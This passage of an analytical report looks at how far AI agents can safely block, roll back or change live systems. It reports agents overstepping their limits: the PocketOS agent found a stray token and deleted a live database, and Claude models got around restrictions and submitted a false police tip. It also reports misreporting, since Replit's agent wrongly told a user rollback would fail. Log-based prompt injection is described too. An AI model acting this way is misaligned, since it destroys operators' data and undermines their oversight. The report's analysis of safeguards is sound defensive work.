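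*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, recommends this kind of rollback for agents' actions, along with checking each action against the live system.

### SENTINEL-RL's reversal scripts

Security actions also need to be reversible. Vallabhaneni and colleagues require a reversal script for each action in their research system, SENTINEL-RL. The script goes on the incident ticket, and an analyst can run it with one click.

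Relying on a newly written script is riskier than restoring a recorded state, as STRATUS does, because the script may contain a mistake that nobody discovers until they need the script. Vallabhaneni and colleagues report no tests of the scripts.

The system starts investigating when a computer makes more than 25 logins in ten seconds. A trained program, which is not a language model, chooses where to look for evidence, such as the company's account directory or its firewall. It needs support from at least two separate sources before it can give a verdict. One language model then explains the proposed action, and a second, the critic, checks that the evidence justifies the action. The critic takes 0.07 seconds, while writing the explanation takes 3.78 seconds, so the critic probably does little more than confirm that the evidence is there.

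Vallabhaneni and colleagues contradict themselves about when SENTINEL-RL needs a person's approval. In one passage, it can't change anything until a person clicks to approve. In another, it carries out reversible measures as soon as the critic approves them, and needs a person only for irreversible ones. SENTINEL-RL therefore acts alone on reversible measures at most.

The test of SENTINEL-RL used login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which cover 58 days, 12,425 users and 17,684 computers. The records include attacks by a red team, people the laboratory allowed to break in as an exercise. On the last eight days, which were not used in training, SENTINEL-RL's precision was 91% and its recall 87%.

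Vallabhaneni and colleagues claim that SENTINEL-RL has the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, but their table lists 0.89 for SENTINEL-RL and 0.92 for LMDetect, an earlier detector. LMDetect found 99% of the attacks, but 14% of its detections were false alarms (a precision of 86%). SENTINEL-RL may still be the better choice for an agent that acts alone because its precision is higher.

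SENTINEL-RL was tested on historical records, without containing anyone. The results measure how well it recognises attacks, but not whether its containment would stop one or whether an analyst could undo a mistake. Its simulated copy of the network, which is meant to catch harmful actions before they happen, has no published results.

### Does an analyst's approval catch mistakes?

Fixed checks don't test the diagnosis, so a company might want an analyst to do so. But analysts shown an AI's verdict of "safe" missed three times as many attacks as analysts who worked without a hint, according to Antipov's (2026) article on the Russian security site SecurityLab, *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*.

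The figure most likely comes from a randomised trial of Microsoft's agent for sorting suspicious emails. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, reports on 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft, each of whom judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Bono, who works for Microsoft, assigned them at random to three groups:

- 52 analysts worked without AI and saw the emails in random order
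- 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it called malicious first
- 59 saw the emails in that same order but didn't know that an agent had sorted them

The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono planted errors by changing some verdicts and substituting plausible explanations. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious. Bono told the group that saw the agent's verdicts that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "harmless" verdicts were correct. Analysts earned more if they were fast and accurate.

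The table compares the group that saw the verdicts with the group that worked without AI.

| Agent's verdict | Truth | Analysts wrong, with verdict | Analysts wrong, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Malicious | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |

The "three times" figure is the ratio of 46% to 17%, or about 2.7. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the percentages correspond to about 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52 people. With groups this small, a true ratio anywhere from about 1.4 to 5 would fit the data.

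The ratio applies only to attacks that the agent got wrong. Each queue contained five malicious emails, and the agent's verdict was right for four of them. Analysts with the agent's verdicts missed an average of 0.94 of the five, and those without AI missed 0.89, so the verdicts hardly changed the total number of missed attacks in this trial.

The lower half of the table is more relevant to approvals, because an agent that proposes a block has judged the target malicious. The differences between the groups there are small enough to be chance, and Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts. But the analysts with AI still agreed with 54% of the wrong verdicts. Those without AI did little better on the same emails, which suggests that the emails were hard to judge.

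If an agent is more accurate than its reviewers, requiring their approval can do more harm than good. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 blocks, 990 of them correct, and analysts review them as accurately as they reviewed the emails. They would stop about five of the ten wrong blocks and reject about 119 correct ones. This is only an illustration, because approving a block is a different task, and analysts who knew that the agent was right 99% of the time would probably reject fewer blocks, both correct and wrong.

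### Alerts that nobody sees

Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless without showing them to an analyst. Bono estimates that analysts using it find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, mostly because they no longer have to read the emails it closes.

The trial's figures also give a rough idea of the cost. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 118 of them malicious, and the agent finds 80% of those, which Bono says is close to what Microsoft measures internally. The agent then closes about 24 malicious emails. If analysts reviewed everything it closed, they would find about 13 of these. At 1.8 minutes per email, that is about two hours of work for each attack found. (Bono's table gives these times in seconds, but they add up only if they are minutes.)

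Bono concludes that the review isn't worthwhile. A bank might well disagree, since two hours of an analyst's time costs far less than many successful frauds. Reviewing a random sample would be cheaper and would at least show how many attacks the agent is missing.

### What a person can add

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Results from emails therefore may not carry over to rollbacks, where an engineer can check the error rate and the time of the release.

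The best reason to keep human approval is that people know things that aren't in the logs. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an agent in a working security operations centre, the agent and the analysts gave opposite verdicts on seven tickets, and each time the agent said malicious and the analyst said benign. Only one of the seven was clearly the agent's error. A computer had contacted a legitimate service that shows a user's public IP address. Some malware uses the same service, and the alert included a link about one such program. The agent treated the link as evidence about that computer.

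Some of the other disagreements were about whether traffic still counted as a problem once the security system had dropped it. The analysts saw nothing left to do. An agent that blocks addresses could have made an unnecessary change in these cases, even though its reading of the traffic was reasonable. On 12 tickets, analysts also had to add details about the device, user or data by hand.

Antipov gives another example, in which a new program appears on ten servers at once. An agent can't tell whether this is an attack or a planned installation unless the administrators have recorded the plan, while a person can phone them and ask. Once a company records its planned changes where the agent can read them, the agent mostly no longer needs to ask a person for this reason.

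Accountability is a weaker argument for having a person approve each action. An approval records which analyst clicked, but it seems unfair to hold them responsible if they had ten seconds to decide and no way to check the evidence. It may be better to hold someone responsible for deciding which actions the agent can take and for reviewing its record.

Rare faults are a stronger argument for human approval, because an agent has no useful track record on them. People may not have seen them either, but they can ask a colleague, notice that something doesn't make sense, or decide to wait. This favours requiring approval for unusual or irreversible actions, especially those that would affect many people.

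Asking analysts about everything else uses up the attention they need for these cases. Antipov cites a February 2026 survey by Vectra AI, which sells attack detection. The organisations surveyed reported almost 3,000 alerts a day and said 63% went unaddressed. Analysts in that position can't study every proposed block.

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), security practitioners ranked over-reliance on language models as a greater risk than the models' tendency to make things up. Many were still willing to adopt them, citing pressure from competitors. They also noted that a model with access to security systems is an attractive target, which is another reason to keep its permissions narrow.

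### Official guidance

Government agencies recommend much the same limits. The main document is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published in May with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), and agencies from Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies consider repetitive, well-defined, low-risk tasks suitable for agents. They advise organisations to introduce agents gradually, restrict their privileges, manage their identities carefully, monitor them continuously and keep them under human oversight.

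In its July advice on using AI for cyber defence, ASD (2026) recommended human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions". An agent could still block an address for ten minutes without asking. The advice doesn't settle whether isolating a laptop is high-impact, which depends on whose laptop it is.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) covers a different problem: agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take and break the limits their operators set. Its ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, but they may also apply to companies that use such agents. They include securing the monitoring, and verifying and strengthening containment before letting an agent resume work, so a company that has pressed its emergency stop shouldn't switch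 the agent back on simply because the alerts have cleared.

The most recent advice is CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026), which reports numerous incidents of attackers using agents against US government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The attackers use familiar methods, but faster and against more targets. CISA urges organisations to name in advance the people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident.

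CISA gives this authority to people and doesn't suggest giving it to agents. But the preparation is largely the same. A company that wants an agent to isolate laptops also has to decide beforehand which ones the agent may isolate, and test that they can be reconnected.

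## What has gone wrong when automated systems changed live services?

The largest recent failure of automated operations happened in October 2025, when Amazon's own software, which used no AI, deleted the addresses of a database service that many websites and apps depend on. The publicly known failures involving language-model agents did less damage, but those agents had much wider permissions.

### AWS loses an address

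Programs reach DynamoDB, AWS's database service, by name. The domain name system (DNS) translates the name into the IP addresses of machines that can handle the request. The set of machines changes constantly, so software keeps the DNS records up to date. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner regularly writes a plan that lists the machines and how much traffic each should get. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

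Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October, two Enactors interfered with each other in AWS's Northern Virginia region:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and started applying it, but unusual delays held it up.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main record for the region and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it ran but was now out of date.
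4. The second Enactor cleaned up by deleting plans much older than its own. These included the plan that the first Enactor had just put into use, so DynamoDB's name no longer led to any address.

From 11:48 p.m., programs that used this name couldn't make new connections to DynamoDB. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so the software couldn't correct the error itself.

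AWS's engineers started investigating immediately and traced the failure to DNS within 50 minutes. They also had to repair some internal tools that the outage had disabled. (The CrowdStrike update of 2024 caused a similar problem by crashing the machines that needed the fix.) They had restored all the DNS records after 2 hours and 37 minutes.

The outage lasted about 12 more hours. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, uses software that must regularly contact each physical server. Those checks had failed while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to reconnect to so many servers at once that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no recovery procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines running the software. EC2 worked normally again at 1:50 the next afternoon. heise online's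 *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging app Signal was down for hours.

Updating a list of addresses is a very narrow task, and restoring the list undid the mistake completely. The mistake still caused widespread disruption because so many other services needed that one record. Giving software a narrow task limits what it can change, but the harm from a bad change also depends on which other systems rely on what was changed.

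The first Enactor checked its plan only once, before the delay, when it should have checked again as it made the change. The clean-up step evidently didn't protect a plan that was in use. STRATUS, the research system that undoes failed repairs, avoids such conflicts by letting only one agent make changes at a time, whereas AWS deliberately ran several Enactors at once. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protections against incorrect plans. It doesn't describe these protections, but a rule against leaving an important name without an address would probably have prevented this outage.

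### Automatic remedies that made things worse

In the same outage, software also repeatedly took healthy machines out of service, which is much closer to a mistaken automatic block. AWS's network load balancers distribute requests among machines, and a separate program regularly tests those machines and removes unhealthy ones. On the morning of 20 October, new machines entered service before their network settings had arrived, so healthy machines sometimes failed the tests. The software removed them, returned them when they next passed, and then removed them again.

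This extra work slowed the testing program, and the delays triggered a second automatic response that took more capacity out of service. Some customers' applications were left with too few machines to handle their traffic.

Connection errors had started at 5:30 a.m. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52, and at 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic removal, which let all the healthy machines return. The removal was completely reversible, but the problem still lasted about four hours. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when tests fail. That limit would have helped whether a fixed rule or a language model chose which machines to remove.

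Another automatic remedy left some customers' databases unusable in Redshift, AWS's data analysis service. Redshift's software replaces a machine when its login credentials expire without renewal. During the outage, it started replacements that it couldn't finish because EC2 couldn't supply new machines. AWS restored the last of the databases more than 28 hours after the outage began. The software should have checked that a new machine was available before starting each replacement.

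AWS also mistakenly locked customers out of its support site for nearly three hours. The site had moved to another region as planned, and it could keep working if the system that supplied account data failed to respond. But that system returned invalid responses, which led the site to block legitimate users. They couldn't open a support case, which is how a customer would normally report a mistaken block.

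### The disputed Kiro incident

In December 2025, AWS had a much smaller outage, and people still disagree about whether an AI agent caused it. The outage interrupted a tool that customers use to analyse their costs, and lasted 13 hours. According to the Financial Times report *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI programming tool, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A later report from the same newspaper, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, repeats the main allegation.

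Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and says a badly configured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or a manual change. It says the interruption was brief and affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the problem.

Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon's public statement doesn't address whether Kiro deleted the environment. If it did, both explanations are partly right, because the agent chose a destructive action and the access controls allowed it. Calling the deletion user error would then identify who should have prevented it, but wouldn't explain why the agent chose it.

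Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers involved hadn't asked a second person to approve the changes, which they would normally do. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which fits either explanation.

Employees and Amazon also disagree about a second incident. Employees cited by The Decoder say it involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. One senior employee described the outages as "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but the Financial Times reports that Amazon also said the second incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements could be true if something went wrong only inside the company.

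Amazon hasn't published how long it took to notice the December failure or how it restored the service. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* also reports Amazon's denial that AI was the cause, but doesn't include those details.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The facts are clearer in a case from April 2026, because both companies involved published accounts. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how the programming agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database on Friday 24 April.

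The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It needed an access token (a key that programs use instead of a password) and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage its web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting storage. The volume held the live database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

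Crane contacted Railway's management within ten minutes. But when a program requested a deletion, Railway carried it out immediately, with no way to undo it, and the most recent backup PocketOS could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

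Crane wrote his post before Railway recovered the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that the customer got all of it back. He explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Only Railway could reverse the deletion, and PocketOS had no way of knowing this was possible when it needed the data. The recovery did not undo the weekend's disruption.

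Abdelwahab also says that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Railway now applies the same delay to deletions made by programs. This seems a better safeguard than asking an agent to confirm a deletion, because an agent that wrongly believes the deletion is right will probably confirm it. The delay works if someone notices the deletion within 48 hours, and Crane noticed within ten minutes.

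The companies disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no useful restrictions and that nothing warned him how much this one could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious. He describes restrictions on which projects and environments a token can reach, but none on which kinds of operation it can perform. A token for managing the live website's domains might therefore still have been able to delete the live database.

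PocketOS had rules against destructive actions, but only as text in the agent's instructions. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code. Deleting storage at Railway isn't a git command, but anyone who understood the rule's purpose would have stopped. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. That may be true, but a language model's later explanation of an action is weak evidence of what led to it.

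An earlier case gives another reason not to rely on an agent's own account. Fortune (2025) reports that an agent from Replit, which sells AI programming tools, deleted a live database and then told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback wouldn't work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, but he might have given up on it if he had believed the agent. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and improving its rollback system.

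### Were these tasks ever narrow or reversible?

| Case | Was the task narrow? | Could someone undo the change? | Missing limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS address records | Yes | Yes, but the later failures took another 12 hours to fix | A check at the moment of the change |
| AWS load balancers | Yes | Yes, by returning the healthy machines | A limit on how much capacity the software could remove |
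| Kiro, as the Financial Times reports it | No, the agent had an engineer's permissions | AWS restored the service, but hasn't published how | A narrower role and a second person's approval |
| PocketOS | The task was, but the token's permissions weren't | Only with Railway's help | A token restricted to its purpose, and a delay before deletion |

The two cases with agents are therefore weak evidence against letting an agent block an address for ten minutes. Neither of the operations agents that Microsoft and AWS sell can carry out deletions, the kind of action that caused the damage at PocketOS.

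But PocketOS hadn't knowingly delegated the deletion of live databases either. Crane thought he had given the agent a small job on a test system. A task is narrow only if the agent's permissions are narrow too, including any it could get from keys left in a file.

### Does a general model stay within its task?

The agent at PocketOS had a problem with its credentials and looked for a way around it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes similar cases, in which Claude models took actions on real websites that nobody had intended. The models exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

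According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. In operations, a missing permission is often the signal that an agent should call an engineer. If an agent's role doesn't allow it to roll back a release, it should report that instead of looking for another credential.

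In the case that received the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, it submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website saying that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The problem was arguably poor limits on the task more than persistence by the model, since submitting a form is an obvious thing to do on a page that contains one. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission.

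Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, but not how common they were. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of test runs reviewed. Anthropic is still searching more runs and has switched off live internet access for its internal tests until it confirms that its new monitoring is reliable. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, reports that Anthropic considers its alignment training (training a model to behave as intended) not yet sufficient for searching the web and operating a computer.

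Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models.

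This result shows that a capable model can exceed its task often enough for a company to need limits that don't depend on the model's cooperation. The one-in-five rate can't be assumed to apply to rollbacks, because a model told to break into a network has more reason to look for ways around obstacles than one choosing between two software versions. An agent that can reach live systems only through a program like Google's Actus has no other credentials to find unless someone has left them within its reach.

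### Misleading log data

An agent can also do harm while staying within its task if somebody gives it false evidence. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a study in which researchers planted misleading data in the records that operations agents read. The agents then compromised the systems they were supposed to look after.

Such attacks are possible because whoever sends a request to a website chooses some of the text that the website records in its log, such as the name of the requested file. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) argues that systems like these should therefore treat logs as partly written by the attacker. It lists several earlier systems that analyse logs or respond to incidents without doing this.

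The first study proposed cleaning the data before the agent reads it, based on the structure the records should have. This blocked the study's attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* recommends separating what the cloud provider recorded from what a client supplied. The software then limits the length of the client's text and marks it as data that the agent must not treat as instructions.

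Both defences are sensible, but an attacker who has studied a defence may get past it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* cites a 2025 paper, *Adaptive attacks break defenses against indirect prompt injection attacks on LLM agents*, on the broader problem of hidden instructions in what an agent reads. Cleaning also can't detect a false record that is well formed. A company therefore still needs to limit what an agent can do when acting on a false record. If a misled agent can block addresses for only ten minutes, and can't block any on the never-block list, the attacker gains little.

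### Has an agent's own block or rollback caused serious harm?

None of the cases above involves an agent causing serious harm by blocking an address or rolling back a release. The load balancers came closest, but fixed rules controlled them. The lack of such a case is mildly reassuring, but less so if one would be unlikely to become public.

Suppose *k* serious incidents have happened, and each has a probability *q* of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that the public hears of none is

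(1 − *q*)ᵏ

If *q* is 90%, the chance that two incidents would both stay hidden is 1%, but if *q* is 10%, the chance that ten would all stay hidden is 35%.

For a very large outage, *q* is close to 1, because millions of people notice when their apps stop working. The absence of reports is therefore good evidence that agents' blocks and rollbacks haven't often caused failures on the scale of October 2025. It is much weaker evidence against smaller failures, such as a mistaken block that keeps a few thousand customers out of an online shop for an afternoon. Those customers see a page that doesn't load and can't tell whether an agent, a fixed rule or their own internet connection is responsible.

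The December incident at AWS shows how easily a smaller failure can stay hidden. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* explains that Amazon's internal report never became public and that the Financial Times learned of the incident from four unnamed people. Without them, it would probably still be unknown. Amazon says no customers asked about it. AWS publishes summaries of some failures, but only seven cover events from August 2019 to October 2025, and as of July 2026 there was none for the December incident.

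Public databases can't fill this gap, because they depend on what others report. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* describes the Kiro case with words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly", and includes Amazon's denial. That is fair, but it leaves open whether the case counts as an AI failure. Entries may also preserve early reports that turn out to be wrong. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes the loss of all backups and significant data, although Railway later recovered everything.

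A company can search its own records and still miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases of Claude breaking into outside systems. In August, the company found a fourth case, from January, in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Most companies that use operations agents probably search their records far less thoroughly.

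Counting outages before and after a company introduces agents wouldn't show whether the agents caused any difference, because other things change at the same time. For example, several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that they were dealing with more urgent incidents each day, which they blamed on job cuts.

A lack of reports could also mean that few agents were acting alone, as Darktrace's survey suggests for security teams at the end of 2025. To estimate the risk, outsiders would need to know how many blocks and rollbacks agents had made without approval, how many of those actions people later reversed, how long the mistakes lasted and how many users they affected. Companies that log their agents' actions could publish most of these figures without naming customers.
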